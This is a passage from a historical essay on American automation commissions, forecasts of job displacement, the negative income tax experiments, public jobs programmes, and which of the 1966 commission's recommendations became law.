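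Leontief and Duchin made this calculation for 89 industries. They found that with rapid computerisation the United States could produce the same output in 2000 with about 8 to 12 percent less labour than the old technology would require. They thought automation need not cause dramatic unemployment if the transition was managed well, and their figure was not a forecast of the unemployment rate.

The National Academies panel found several weaknesses in the study. The estimates of how much labour a computer saved came from limited case studies, and the two economists assumed that computers would spread fast. They also assumed that no technology except computers would improve, so they projected more farm jobs by 2000, even though extending the trend since 1947 would have shown fewer.

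The headline figure cannot be tested, because nobody can observe how much labour the America of 2000 would have needed with 1970s technology. Their projection for clerical workers is easier to check. They expected the clerical share of employment to fall from about 18 percent in 1978 to about 11 percent in 2000 if computers spread quickly. The actual share in 2000 was about 14 percent, under a slightly different classification. The share fell, as they predicted, but the number of clerical workers still grew because total employment rose by more than 40 percent.

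For a rival forecast of clerical jobs, David Roessner and his colleagues asked specialists how office equipment would improve and applied the answers to a list of clerical tasks. They concluded that the equipment could displace up to 40 percent of clerical workers in finance and insurance by 2000. But they assumed that clerks' duties would stay the same, and they played down the chance that cheaper clerical work would lead firms to want more of it. Paul Osterman had looked at what happened in the 1970s. He found that computers first reduced the number of clerks and managers in an industry, and that some of the jobs came back a few years later.

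Forecasts for robots varied even more widely. The National Academies panel compared three:

| Forecast | Jobs that robots would displace |
|---|---|
| Ayres and Miller (1983) | 1.5 million with existing robots, up to 4 million by 2005 |
| Hunt and Hunt (1983) | 68,000 to 134,000 by 1990 |
| Howell (1985) | 168,000 to 718,000 by 1990 |

Robert Ayres and Steven Miller estimated which jobs robots would be able to do from the answers of 16 firms, almost all of them in the car industry. Allan and Timothy Hunt estimated how many robots companies would buy. David Howell used an input-output model and assumed that between 72,000 and 285,000 robots would be at work in 1990, but the real number was about 40,000. His results imply roughly two and a half lost jobs per robot, so 40,000 robots would have displaced about 100,000 people, well within the Hunts' range. The robots' technical ability was a poor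 guide to the jobs they would take, and Howell overestimated job losses, despite his more elaborate model, because he assumed companies would buy too many robots.

Input-output analysis was safest when used to study the past. In 1986 two economists, Young and Lawson, calculated how many workers the country would have needed to produce its 1984 output with 1972 methods, and compared this with actual employment. Labour needed per unit of output had fallen in 65 of 79 industries, but in 44 industries sales had grown enough for employment to rise. Young and Lawson could not tell how much of the extra demand came from the lower prices that new technology had made possible.

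### The American panel of 1987

The American inquiry came last. *Technology and Employment* (Cyert and Mowery 1987) traces it to a 1983 symposium of the National Academy of Engineering, where speakers disagreed about the long-run effect of technology on jobs. Richard Cyert, the president of Carnegie Mellon University, chaired a panel that met for 18 months from September 1985. Its membership was much like that of the US Automation Commission. Morton Bahr led the communications workers' union, as Joseph Beirne of the commission had, and Douglas Fraser had led the car workers' union, as had Walter Reuther, another commission member. The sponsors included three government agencies, the main union federation, IBM and General Motors.

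The panel's main finding resembled that of the 1966 commission. The panel did not expect technology to raise total unemployment significantly, though it expected some people to suffer painful losses. It reasoned that new methods cut costs and prices, so customers either buy more of the same product or spend the savings on something else. Like the commissioners, the panel thought most inventions spread slowly enough for governments to prepare.

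The National Academies panel described the earlier report a little carelessly, writing that the commission had shared the 1930s fear of a "glut of productivity," a view the commissioners had rejected.

The more important difference was over demand. The commissioners had blamed weak spending for high unemployment and wanted the government to keep demand up. The panel agreed that technology played only a limited part in total employment but decided that policies on total demand were outside its task. Its reassurance therefore depended on others managing the economy well, which was a large assumption five years after unemployment had reached 10.8 percent.

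The 1966 commission worried about whether the country would buy everything it could produce. Two decades later, after a long productivity slowdown, the National Academies panel worried instead that productivity was growing too slowly, and it based its argument on foreign trade. It held that Americans would lose more jobs if their firms adopted new technology slowly than if they adopted it quickly. If foreign firms cut their costs faster, Americans would have to accept fewer jobs, lower wages or a weaker dollar.

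The shared part of the diagnosis held up in the late 1990s, when productivity growth picked up sharply and unemployment still fell. Leontief had given his own warning in a 1982 essay, just as unemployment passed 10 percent. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) looks back at that essay and notes that the rate later fell to 5.5 percent or lower several times.

The panel wanted displaced workers to have more training, help with finding jobs, and loans to retrain, move or start a business. It estimated that between 1 million and 2.3 million Americans lost their jobs permanently each year, and that 20 to 30 percent of displaced workers lacked basic skills such as reading and arithmetic. The proposed programme would cost between $131 million and $1.8 billion a year, depending on how many people took part. The existing federal programme for displaced workers cost about $200 million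 and offered little long-term training. The panel also wanted federal action to give workers at least two to three months' notice of closures and large layoffs. One member, the economist Anne Krueger, dissented from that recommendation.

The National Academies panel considered pay more directly than the commission had, but it read the evidence too optimistically. It saw little sign that technology, rather than slow growth, was making incomes more unequal. Yet the pay gap between graduates and other workers was already widening, and in 1992 the economists Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy traced much of that change to employers' growing demand for educated workers, which they linked partly to technology.

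## Trials of guaranteed income and public jobs

The US Automation Commission proposed that the government create jobs for people whom employers passed over even in good times, and that it consider guaranteeing every family a minimum income. Neither proposal depended on a forecast of how many jobs would disappear. The United States tried both ideas on a large scale over the next 15 years, so there is better evidence about them than about most of the commission's recommendations.

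### What the commission proposed

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress expected tax cuts and public spending to create work for most people. But it thought that raising demand until employers hired even the workers they usually take last would push up prices. It therefore wanted the government to start with those workers and create jobs that suited them. It recommended spending "perhaps $2 billion" at first on about 500,000 additional full-time jobs, enough for roughly one unemployed person in six. The programme would run for five years and grow each year if experience and the labour market allowed.

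Washington would provide most of the money, while cities, states and charities would do much of the hiring. The sum works out at $4,000 a job. A full-time worker on the minimum wage of $1.25 an hour earned about $2,600 a year, which left money for higher pay, supervision or training. Employers would have to treat the recruits as regular staff and could not use them to cut their existing workforce. The members thought hospitals, schools, parks and other services could use 5.3 million such people, well above the number out of work. This estimate, taken from unpublished sources, is a better guide to how far the country had neglected its public services than to how many jobs officials could organise.

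The commissioners were more cautious about a guaranteed income than about public jobs. They asked Congress only to give "serious study" to a negative income tax, and did not choose a plan or an income level. They argued that technology had made the country rich enough to end poverty, whereas the Triple Revolution memorandum based its case on jobs running out.

The plans they mentioned would have cost between $2 billion and more than $20 billion a year. The cheapest would have paid each family 14 percent of the tax allowances it was too poor to use, or about $520 a year for a family of five with no income. Closing half the gap between poor families' incomes and the poverty line would have cost $5 billion to $8 billion.

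### How a negative income tax works

In the mid-1960s, fewer than a quarter of poor Americans received any welfare. The main programme for families, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, paid an average of $34 a month per person. In many places officials refused to pay a household with an able-bodied man in it, so an unemployed father could make his children eligible for aid by leaving. In principle, a family on welfare also lost a dollar of benefit for every dollar it earned.

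A negative income tax replaces this rule with a gentler one:

payment = guarantee − reduction rate × earnings

*The Negative Income Tax and Other Welfare Proposals* (Peel, 1967), a paper for members of Congress, worked through a plan by the economist Milton Friedman. A family of four with no earnings would get $1,500 a year, and the payment would fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned. The table compares this plan with a welfare programme that has the same guarantee but reduces the payment by a full dollar for each dollar earned.

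| Earnings | Total income under old welfare rules | Total income under the negative income tax |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

A mother on welfare who took a part-time job for $1,000 a year would be no better off under the old rules, but would gain $500 under Friedman's plan. Congress changed the rules in 1967 to let welfare recipients keep the first $30 they earned each month and a third of the rest.

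Raising the guarantee toward the poverty line is expensive. If a family is guaranteed $1,500 and loses 50 cents of it for each dollar earned, payments stop when earnings reach $3,000. But $1,500 was less than half the poverty line. Doubling the guarantee to $3,000 at the same rate would extend payments to families earning up to $6,000, when the typical American family had about $7,000. The government could limit this by taking back more of each dollar earned, but that would reduce the reward for working, which was the problem with welfare.

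The economist James Tobin proposed guaranteeing a family of five $2,000 a year and reducing the payment by only a third of what the family earned. He estimated the cost at $14 billion a year before any savings on welfare. He thought even this guarantee was too low and an adequate one might cost $25 billion.

Economists could predict part of the effect on work without an experiment. A couple who had never qualified for welfare would probably work less, since the payment would make time off easier to afford and each extra hour of work would bring in less. Economists could not predict whether a single mother already on welfare would work more or less, because she would now keep more of what she earned. Nobody knew how large either effect would be.

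### The income experiments

The Office of Economic Opportunity, the federal antipoverty agency, paid for an experiment to find out, and three more followed. In each, researchers assigned some families at random to receive a negative income tax and others to a control group that did not, then compared how much they worked. Burtless, in *The Work Response*, collected the results:

| Experiment | Families | Husbands' hours | Wives' hours | Single mothers' hours |
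|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania, 1968–72 | 1,357 | −1% | −25% | Not studied |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina, 1969–73 | 809 | −3% | −28% | No estimate |
| Gary, Indiana, 1971–74 | 1,780 | −7% | +5% | −30% |
| Seattle and Denver, 1971–82 | 4,800 | −9% | −18% | −14% |
| Weighted average | | −7% | −17% | −17% |

Sources differ slightly on how many families took part. For New Jersey, *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024) gives 1,216 at the start and 983 at the end. Losing nearly a fifth of the families could distort the comparison if those who left one group differed from those who left the other.

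Husbands worked an average of 119 fewer hours a year than they would have otherwise, or about three full-time weeks. The percentage drops for wives look large because many did little paid work to begin with. In New Jersey, a 25 percent drop was about an hour a week.

Moffitt (1981) found in *The negative income tax* that most men did not change their hours. Average hours fell because a few men spent longer out of work, usually between jobs. In Gary, steel companies laid off many workers early in the experiment. As the mills recovered, men with the guarantee went back to work more slowly than men without it, probably because they were using it as unemployment insurance. This is the closest the experiments came to the commission's concern with displaced workers. The men may have used the time to look for better jobs, but Moffitt found no sign that participants' earnings later rose.

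Even modest reductions in work made the payments an expensive way to raise incomes. In Seattle and Denver, couples received about $2,700 a year more than the control group got from existing programmes, in 1985 prices. Husbands and wives together earned about $1,800 less, so their incomes rose by only about $900. Burtless concluded that taxpayers had spent $3 to make these families $1 better off.

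That ratio gives no value to the time people gained, although some used it to look after children or study. It also applies only to couples. In *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, Munnell reported estimates that under a national plan, couples' lower earnings would offset 40 to 58 percent of the extra payments, compared with only 16 to 20 percent for single mothers.

### How far to trust the results

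Unlike the control group, families who received payments had a reason to hide earnings. In Gary, the apparent fall in earnings disappeared entirely when researchers checked families' reports against employers' records. In Seattle and Denver, the fall in wives' earnings nearly disappeared as well. Some of the reported reduction in work therefore never happened, although Burtless pointed out that hidden earnings cost taxpayers as much as a real reduction. The economist Orley Ashenfelter replied that a national programme could avoid most of the problem by using government earnings records.

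Families also knew that the payments would end, usually after three years. In *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (2005), Levine, Watts and colleagues, several of whom had helped to run the experiments, compared a temporary programme to a sale on laundry soap. People stock up while soap is cheap, and they could likewise take more time off work than they would under a permanent programme. But a worker with a steady job may take less, because three years of payments may not be worth the risk of losing it.

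In Seattle and Denver, about a quarter of the families were promised payments for five years. Husbands in these families cut their hours by as much as 13 percent, roughly double the reduction in the three-year group. A generous permanent programme would therefore probably reduce work by more than the averages in the table. Moffitt calculated that a guarantee at 65 percent of the poverty line, closer to what Congress was considering, would have a smaller effect.

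More recent work by the economist Craig Riddell found that random assignment had failed in Gary and Seattle, where the families who got payments differed from the control group from the start. In New Jersey, Denver and a similar Canadian experiment in Manitoba, he found much larger reductions in work than the accepted figures. In *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax*, Riddell and Riddell (2024) found some increases in work among single mothers in Denver and Manitoba, which is plausible for those who had been on welfare and could now keep more of their pay.

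Children also benefited in some of the experiments. Teenagers in families that got payments worked less, but they spent nearly all of that time on extra schooling. Levine and colleagues reported better attendance and test scores among younger pupils in rural North Carolina, and fewer underweight babies among the mothers most at risk in Gary. These gains did not appear at every site, and the researchers had designed the experiments to measure work. Families spent the payments in much the same way as their other income, contrary to fears that the poor would waste the money.

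### The dispute over divorce

The most damaging result, reported by the sociologists Lyle Groeneveld, Michael Hannan and Nancy Tuma, was that the payments in Seattle and Denver had raised the breakup rate of black and white couples by 40 to 60 percent. Supporters had expected the opposite, because a negative income tax would help couples, who often could not get welfare.

Marital breakups increased most under the least generous plans, which paid about the same as welfare or less, and did not increase under the most generous ones. This pattern was odd from the beginning, because if payments let unhappy wives afford to leave, the most generous plans should have broken up the most marriages.

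The economist Glen Cain later reproduced the result from the same data and then changed the analysis. He left out couples without children, separated families who got only money from those who were also offered training, and used all five years of the longer programme. The effects on break-ups became small and inconsistent. Tuma answered that Cain's own figures still showed 17 percent more break-ups among white couples and 31 percent more among black couples. She thought these differences fell short of statistical significance only because he had divided the sample into such small groups.

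She was right that an effect can be real without being statistically significant. But Riddell found that the increase came entirely from Seattle, where the two groups had not been comparable at the start. The experiments therefore give no good reason to think that a guaranteed income breaks up marriages, though they were too small to rule out a modest effect.

Politicians acted on the finding before it was reanalyzed. Daniel Patrick Moynihan had promoted a guaranteed income in Nixon's White House, but as a senator he withdrew his support when he heard the finding. Levine and colleagues believe that it greatly helped to kill President Carter's welfare plan. They may overstate its effect, since Carter's bill had stalled in the House before the main Senate hearings on the experiments in November 1978.

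### From the Heineman commission to the Earned Income Tax Credit

The US Automation Commission probably had little to do with the experiments. The antipoverty agency had put a negative income tax in its five-year plan in 1965, several months before the commission reported. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Materials related to welfare research and experimentation* (1978), the agency's officials failed to persuade Johnson to propose a law, so they decided to collect evidence instead. Friedman, Tobin and Robert Lampman had already published the plans that the commissioners cited.

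The commission did make the idea more respectable, since business and union leaders had both signed the report. In July 1966 *Income Without Work*, a critical piece published by the free-market foundation FEE, cited the commission as proof that the guaranteed income was no longer the proposal of "a few starry-eyed private individuals". This overstated the commission's commitment, because its members had asked only for a study.

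Support for a guaranteed income then grew quickly. Remapping Debate's *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun* describes a consensus among academics and activists on the left and right. In May 1968, more than 1,000 economists signed a letter in favour. The Kerner Commission, which investigated the urban riots of 1967, also recommended a guaranteed income in 1968.

In January 1968 Johnson appointed another commission, led by the railway executive Ben Heineman, to review all the welfare programmes. Its study was much like the one the Automation Commission had asked Congress for, although there is no sign that Johnson was acting on that request. In November 1969 the Heineman commission recommended a negative income tax that would pay a family of four $2,400 a year and stop when the family earned $4,800.

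By then Nixon had announced his own plan. Zelleke suggests in *Fifty Years Later, Reflecting on the Defeat of Nixon's Family Assistance Plan* that the Heineman inquiry helped to prompt it, but Nixon gave his speech on 8 August, three months before Heineman's report came out. His Family Assistance Plan offered $500 a year for each adult and $300 for each child, or $1,600 for a family of four. Families could keep the first $720 they earned and half of anything above it, so payments to a family of four would stop when its earnings reached $3,920. The plan would have covered poor couples with jobs, who were mostly left out of welfare.

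In 1970 the administration pressed the New Jersey researchers to publish early results, which showed little effect on work. Opponents called the results premature, with some justification. The House passed the plan that April by 243 votes to 155, but the Senate Finance Committee rejected it in November. Conservative senators showed that a family could lose food stamps, public housing and medical help as its earnings rose, and end up poorer by working more. Welfare campaigners also attacked the plan, because its $1,600 was less than some northern states already paid.

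People who appeared to agree on a guaranteed income had very different aims. Friedman wanted the payment to replace most other social programmes, including old-age insurance, while Tobin wanted to keep old-age insurance and improve it. Congress considered another version of Nixon's plan in 1971 and 1972 but kept only the part for the old, the blind and the disabled, who have had a national minimum income, called Supplemental Security Income, since 1974.

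Russell Long, the Louisiana senator who chaired the Finance Committee, preferred to reward work. In 1975 Congress adopted his idea as the Earned Income Tax Credit. It paid families with children 10 percent of their first $4,000 of earnings, up to $400, then shrank to nothing as income rose to $8,000. Long had borrowed the idea of paying the poor through the tax system but removed the guarantee, so a family with no earnings got nothing. Congress has since made the credit far larger, and it now goes to more than 20 million households a year. It helps displaced workers who have found badly paid jobs, but not those who are still looking for work.

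### Public jobs, 1971 to 1981

The commission's proposal for public jobs was also one of several. The Works Progress Administration had employed more than 3 million people at its peak in the 1930s, and the Kerner Commission asked for a million public jobs in 1968. Senator Clark, who had doubted in 1964 that the country needed another report, proposed an emergency jobs programme in 1967, but the Senate voted it down. The Automation Commission's report may have strengthened the case for them, but Congress acted only after unemployment rose again.

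Nixon vetoed a jobs bill in 1970 because he objected to permanent subsidised employment, which the commission had recommended. When unemployment reached 6 percent in 1971, he accepted a two-year programme. It cost $2.25 billion and employed about 185,000 people at its peak in July 1972 (Cook, Adams and Rawlins, *The Public Service Employment Program*, 1985). The commission had wanted to start with the people employers were least likely to hire, but local governments could take almost anyone who had been out of work for a week. They chose the applicants who fitted in most easily, and about three-quarters of the recruits had at least finished high school.

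The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 provided a smaller number of jobs in places with high unemployment. Congress added a larger programme to fight the recession of 1974 and 1975, and Carter expanded it in 1977. Enrolment rose from about 300,000 in May 1977 to 755,000 in April 1978, which was 50% more than the commission's first target. But unemployment had grown too, so the programme reached only about one unemployed person in eight.

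The commissioners had advised officials to expand as they learned. Instead, local governments had to fill more than 400,000 places in under a year. Some recruits were ineligible, newspapers reported fraud, and critics mocked federally funded jobs at yoga centres. *Public Sector Job Creation* (Grinker, 1996) attributes much of the damage to haste.

Congress tightened the rules in 1978. New recruits had to be poor and to have been out of work for months, employers could no longer top up their wages, and nobody could stay for more than 18 months. The programme was now much closer to what the commission had wanted, but local governments lost interest, because they had taken part largely to get capable people to run their services. In one large city, new recruits averaged five years' schooling, and many could not read. Cities now passed most of the recruits on to schools and charities. The commissioners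 had underestimated how hard it would be to provide regular jobs, held to normal standards, for the people employers least wanted.

President Reagan persuaded Congress to end the programme on 30 September 1981. GAO's *Implementation of the Phaseout of CETA Public Service Jobs* (1982), a report by federal auditors, found that 44.9 percent of the former participants had jobs afterwards. This low figure is hard to interpret because they had lost their places as a severe recession began, and it includes no comparison with similar people who had never taken part. Studies that made such comparisons generally found that public jobs raised women's later earnings and did little for men's.

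### How many of the jobs were new

The main economic objection was that cities would use federal money for jobs they would have paid for anyway. Suppose a city plans to hire ten park-keepers, then receives federal money for ten public jobs and uses it to hire the same ten people. The federal government has paid for ten jobs, but no more people are at work than there would have been without the money. The evaluators called this displacement, but "substitution" is a clearer word because nobody need lose a job.

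Early statistical studies were discouraging. The economists George Johnson and James Tomola estimated in 1977 that within two years hardly any of the jobs were additional. They compared the number of local government workers with an estimate of how many there would have been without the programme. Past trends were a poor guide for that estimate because cities were then in financial trouble and cutting back. Studies of government payrolls also missed the many recruits who worked for charities.

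At Congress's request, a team of researchers studied the jobs more closely, visiting about 40 places four times between 1977 and 1980. They read budgets, interviewed officials and judged whether each job would have existed without the federal money. In *Public Service Employment* (1985), Cook, Adams and Rawlins reported that substitution accounted for 18 percent of the jobs in July 1977, 15 percent that December and 11 percent by the end of 1980.

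These figures depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. In July 1977 they classified another 31 percent of the jobs as maintaining existing services that cities would otherwise have had to cut. They counted these jobs as additional, which is correct if the cuts would have happened, but mayors had every reason to tell them so. If the researchers were wrong about all of these jobs, the rate of substitution was about half. Grinker cites another study, by William Mirengoff and Lester Rindler, which found that the cities under the most financial pressure created the fewest additional jobs.

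Ellwood and Welty, in *Public Service Employment and Mandatory Work*, reviewed many such programmes and concluded that careful management can keep substitution, the use of recruits to replace regular staff, near 25 percent, which seems a reasonable estimate. At that rate, a government that pays $10,000 for each job spends about $13,300 for each additional one. Substitution was low after 1978 because cities had little use for the recruits in regular jobs, which was itself a drawback.

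### Recent income trials

Interest in guaranteed income revived in the 2010s, partly because of new fears about automation. The strongest recent American trial ran from 2020 to 2023 in Texas and Illinois. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped pay for it. The economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month.

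They published their main findings on work in 2024. People who got $1,000 worked one to two fewer hours a week than the control group, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. For each dollar paid, the household's other income fell by about 21 cents. Recipients spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else and did not move into better jobs.

The loss of earnings was much smaller than in Seattle and Denver, where couples' earnings fell by about two-thirds of the amount they received. Vivalt's payments stayed the same however much people earned, so recipients kept the full gain from each extra hour of work, apart from any effect on their other benefits. A negative income tax takes away part of that gain by reducing payments as earnings rise. The new trial therefore confirms that money alone makes people work a little less, but it does not test the rest of the design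 that the commission asked Congress to study.

A German trial, which reported in 2025, gave 122 single people €1,200 a month for three years and found no reduction in work. With so few recipients, it could easily have missed a drop of one hour a week in working time, so it does not contradict the American result.

Recent evidence about children is more disappointing than the findings from North Carolina. In the Baby's First Years trial, researchers gave about 1,000 poor American mothers either $333 or $20 a month, starting soon after they gave birth. In 2025 they reported that children whose mothers received the larger payment were no further ahead in language or behaviour by the age of four. The payments were smaller than those of the 1970s. The children were also younger, so benefits at school may still appear.

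The new trials do not overturn the main result of the old experiments, that a guaranteed income leads people to work somewhat less but does not cause most of them to stop. They add little evidence about how a permanent programme would affect work, because recipients again knew the money would end. A worker of 50 who loses a trade might retire on an income guaranteed for life, but could hardly do so on three years of payments.

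## What became law and what was dropped

Besides public jobs and a minimum income, the US Automation Commission made dozens of recommendations. Eight of them dealt with education, finding work and moving for it, pensions, poor regions and how the government should set its goals. Congress eventually enacted one of the eight, pension insurance, but the idea was older than the commission. Officials tried weaker versions of five others and never adopted the remaining two.

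### Reception in 1966

Early news coverage focused on the minimum income. The Press' *Guaranteed Incomes Plan In U.S* (1966), an Associated Press story in a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the commission wanted every family to have at least $3,000 a year, though the members had asked only for a study and named no figure. The story also quoted their remark that "today's more advanced ideas will be commonplace tomorrow" and suggested that they expected controversy, but the remark was about the severance pay, retraining and other help that private employers gave displaced workers.

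The White House responded politely but made no commitment. In his manpower message of 8 March, *Annual Message to the Congress*, Johnson (1966) mentioned the report in the last of six instructions and got the commission's name slightly wrong. He referred the recommendations to two presidential committees for advice, including the labour-management committee that had studied automation before the commission existed.

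Johnson had just sent Congress a bill to improve the employment service, based on the work of a separate task force of businessmen, union leaders and educators. The hearings, published as *Manpower Services Act of 1966 and Employment Service Act of 1966* (U.S. Congress, 1966), began on 7 March, the day before he first asked for advice on the commission's version.

Wassily Leontief, in The New York Review of Books, liked the commission's remedies much more than its diagnosis. He called the recommendations "imaginative and comprehensive" and particularly welcomed the call for better federal statistics. But he thought the members had avoided the hardest questions because they were determined to agree. They did leave their long argument over working hours out of the report.

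Ludwig (1966), writing in the literary magazine *Partisan Review*, distrusted the whole effort. Dozens of articles had appeared as soon as Johnson appointed the commission, and Ludwig joked that they were as "spontaneous as a Presidential press conference". The report was easy to find, because *Automation and economic progress* (Bowen and Mangum, 1966) condensed it and some of the supporting studies into a 170-page book from a commercial publisher.

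### Full employment and the war

By the time the report came out, the problem that had led Congress to ask for it was disappearing. Unemployment was 3.7 percent in February 1966, the lowest since 1953. Johnson now worried that shortages of machinists, building craftsmen, teachers and nurses would slow growth and raise prices. In his *Statement by the President on the Manpower Message* (Johnson 1966), issued the same day, he complained that too many skilled jobs "go begging".

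Unemployment kept falling as the war in Vietnam expanded, and The American Interest describes the automation debate as ending "almost in an instant". The war also competed with other programmes for money. Military spending rose from about $51 billion in the 1965 budget year to about $82 billion in 1968, when Congress raised income tax on condition that the government cut $6 billion from other planned spending. The Democrats had also lost 47 seats in the House in November 1966, so Johnson had fewer votes for new social programmes.

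The commission had blamed high unemployment on weak spending, and it became easier to ignore when the boom seemed to prove it right. Displaced workers still needed help, but few voters were demanding it by then.

Low unemployment does not explain what happened to every proposal, because a country short of workers has more reason to match people with vacancies and help them move. Johnson asked how to get the unemployed to places where employers could not find staff.

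### What happened to each proposal

| Proposal | What followed | Date | Evidence that the report caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years of free public education | Federal grants for poorer students; free community college in some states | 1972; mostly since 2015 | Very weak: a presidential commission had proposed it in 1947 |
| National computerised job matching | Local job banks, then a national website | 1968–2007 | Weak: California was already experimenting, and Baltimore had its own reasons |
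| Wholly federal employment service | States kept their role | – | None |
| Permanent relocation aid | Aid mainly for workers who lost jobs to imports | 1974–2022 | Very weak: a 1962 law already offered it |
| Reinsurance of private pensions | Compulsory federal insurance | 1974 | Weak: a senator had introduced a bill in 1964 |
| Regional development led by Federal Reserve banks | Congress used other bodies | From 1965 | None |
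| System of social accounts | A federal study and three volumes of statistics | 1966–80 | Moderate: close timing and some of the same people |
| Standing body on national goals | A White House staff that produced one report | 1969–70 | Weak: similar aim but a different kind of body |

### Job matching and the employment service

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress wanted a national bank of vacancies and job seekers, with local computer centres sending data to it through regional ones. It thought the technology was ready and the cost reasonable.

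The first job bank was much simpler. GAO's *Employment Security Operations*, a federal audit from 1972, traces it to complaints from employers in Baltimore. By 1967 the city had so many job programmes that personnel offices were constantly answering calls from people trying to place applicants. The state employment service kept its vacancies in paper files, could not copy them all to its other offices, and often sent too many people for one job.

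State officials and the Chamber of Commerce worked out a solution, which started in May 1968. Each night a computer printed a book of all the vacancies, and by the second year the state was sending 60 copies to 25 places every day. Interviewers still did the matching themselves, looking through the book for suitable jobs and checking with a central office before sending anyone to an employer.

The Department of Labor copied Baltimore's job bank, and 88 metropolitan areas had one by June 1971. By then, the retraining act required the department to set up a national programme that used computers and telecommunications to match workers with jobs. The commission had proposed something close to this, so its report may have influenced the law even if it did not inspire the Baltimore project.

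GAO found that after Baltimore introduced its job bank, employers got fewer unwanted calls and listed more vacancies, but the number of people placed in jobs fell in each of the first two years. The state had also overstated its placements by 21 percent. Employers said that many applicants were unqualified or unreliable, which a better list of vacancies could not change. The auditors only compared Baltimore before and after the job bank, so they could not show how many people would have found work without it. Still, their findings suggest that the commissioners expected too much from information alone.

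Computers later took over some of the matching. *U.S. Employment Service's Automated Matching System* describes a method called keywording, which compares terms describing a worker with terms describing a job. The system could also match workers to vacancies with the same occupation code, which is quick but can miss a person who could easily do a job with a slightly different code.

By the late 1990s, the country had something much closer to the commission's plan. America's Job Bank listed vacancies nationwide online, and Route Fifty's *Labor promotes IT programming job openings on Web* (1998) reports that the site had added a section for computer jobs, including work on the year 2000 bug. But commercial job sites were growing too. Workforce's *America's Job Bank Gets Laid Off* (2006) reports that the Department of Labor decided the site duplicated private services and was no longer worth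 its cost, and set a closing date of 30 June 2007. Some state officials objected, warning in Workforce's *States and Feds Differ on Sharing Job Listings* that the country would lose the national labour exchange the law called for.

According to O'Leary and Eberts (2008), in *The Wagner-Peyser Act and U.S. Employment Service*, the states' association joined with a non-profit group of 475 mostly very large employers to run a replacement national site, and 47 states had signed up by 2008. Some of the commissioners had preferred something similar in 1966, a non-profit corporation under joint public and private ownership, but the states' arrangement arose 40 years later because the federal government had withdrawn.

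The commission also wanted the federal government to take over the employment offices. The federal government already paid for them, but the states ran them, some much better than others, and many labour markets crossed state lines. The bills of 1966 would have kept this partnership and reformed it, but even they had difficulty in Congress. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Manpower services act of 1966* (1966), a report of 27 June on one of the bills, includes separate statements by individual senators. The training association ATD's *Washington Report* (1966) still described that bill as a proposal in September, and it never became law.

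Governors defended their role even when the federal government was reorganising only its own departments. ATD's *Washington Report* (1969) says that several governors and the Johnson administration had opposed a plan by Willard Wirtz, Johnson's Secretary of Labor, to merge federal employment bureaus. Wirtz's successor, George Shultz, carried out a similar plan in March 1969 with Nixon's support.

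The Employment Service was still a federal-state partnership in 1999, with more than 1,800 local offices (Pasternak and Lordeman, *The Employment Service*). The commission had also asked for more money for the service, but O'Leary and Eberts calculated that its federal funding fell by 49 percent after inflation between 1984 and 2008. They reviewed evidence that the service's referrals shortened unemployment at low cost, so the cuts were probably a mistake.

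### Pension insurance

About 25 million Americans had private pension plans in 1966. Employers usually funded these plans over many years, so a plan could run short if the company closed. When Studebaker shut its car plant in South Bend, workers who had reached 60 got their full pensions. About 4,000 younger workers with long service got around 15 percent of what they had earned, and others got nothing.

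Reinsurance spreads this risk by having every plan pay a small premium into a common fund, which covers the shortfall when a plan fails. If a bankrupt company owes pensions worth $10 million and its plan has $6 million, the fund pays the other $4 million, up to a limit for each pensioner. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress compared this to the insurance of bank deposits, but asked only for "careful study".

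Congress went further in 1974 with the Employee Retirement Income Security Act. The act created the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which at first charged most plans $1 a year for each member. It also gave workers the right to keep their pensions after a certain length of service, even if they changed jobs. The commission had hoped more employers would offer this but had not asked Congress to require it.

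The law closely resembles the commission's suggestion, but the campaign for it had started earlier. Walter Reuther's car workers' union, which represented the Studebaker workers, was already promoting pension insurance. Senator Vance Hartke of Indiana, Studebaker's home state, introduced a bill in 1964. Jacob Javits, who had also called for an automation commission, began a long campaign for wider pension reform in 1967. Hearings and a television documentary in 1972 publicised the stories of workers who had lost their pensions.

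Congress would probably have passed much the same law without the commission, though Reuther may have brought the idea to the commission, and the business members' signatures may have made the idea more respectable.

### Education, moving and poor regions

The commission wanted everyone to have two free years at a community college or technical school after high school. In 1947, a commission appointed by President Truman had also recommended two free years, and California's community colleges already charged no tuition. Enrolment in public two-year colleges rose from about 1 million in 1965 to nearly 4 million in 1975, mainly because states built colleges for the baby boomers.

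In 1972 Congress chose to give grants to students from poorer families, who could spend them at private colleges and universities as well. The grants were closer to the commission's separate proposal that no qualified student should miss college for lack of money. California introduced fees in 1984. Tennessee made community college free for new high school graduates in 2015, and other states followed. President Biden failed to get a national version through Congress in 2021.

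The commission wanted relocation aid to cover more than moving costs. Families would be able to visit a new town before moving, and would get counselling and help with housing. The commission also thought the programme might need to cover losses on the sale of a house. The federal government was already testing relocation aid under a 1963 law, but did not turn the experiment into a general programme. The Trade Act of 1974 paid most of the moving costs of workers who had lost their jobs to imports, continuing an approach that Congress had begun in 1962. Workers who lost their jobs to machines usually had no such help. Few people used the relocation aid for trade-affected workers, and the trade programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

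The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress proposed a surprisingly large role for the Federal Reserve in helping poor regions. Each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts would have a development council, a bank to invest in new companies, a technical institute and a federal official to coordinate aid. The districts matched natural economic regions better than the states did, but the Reserve banks' main work was managing money and supervising banks. Even some of the commissioners opposed the plan.

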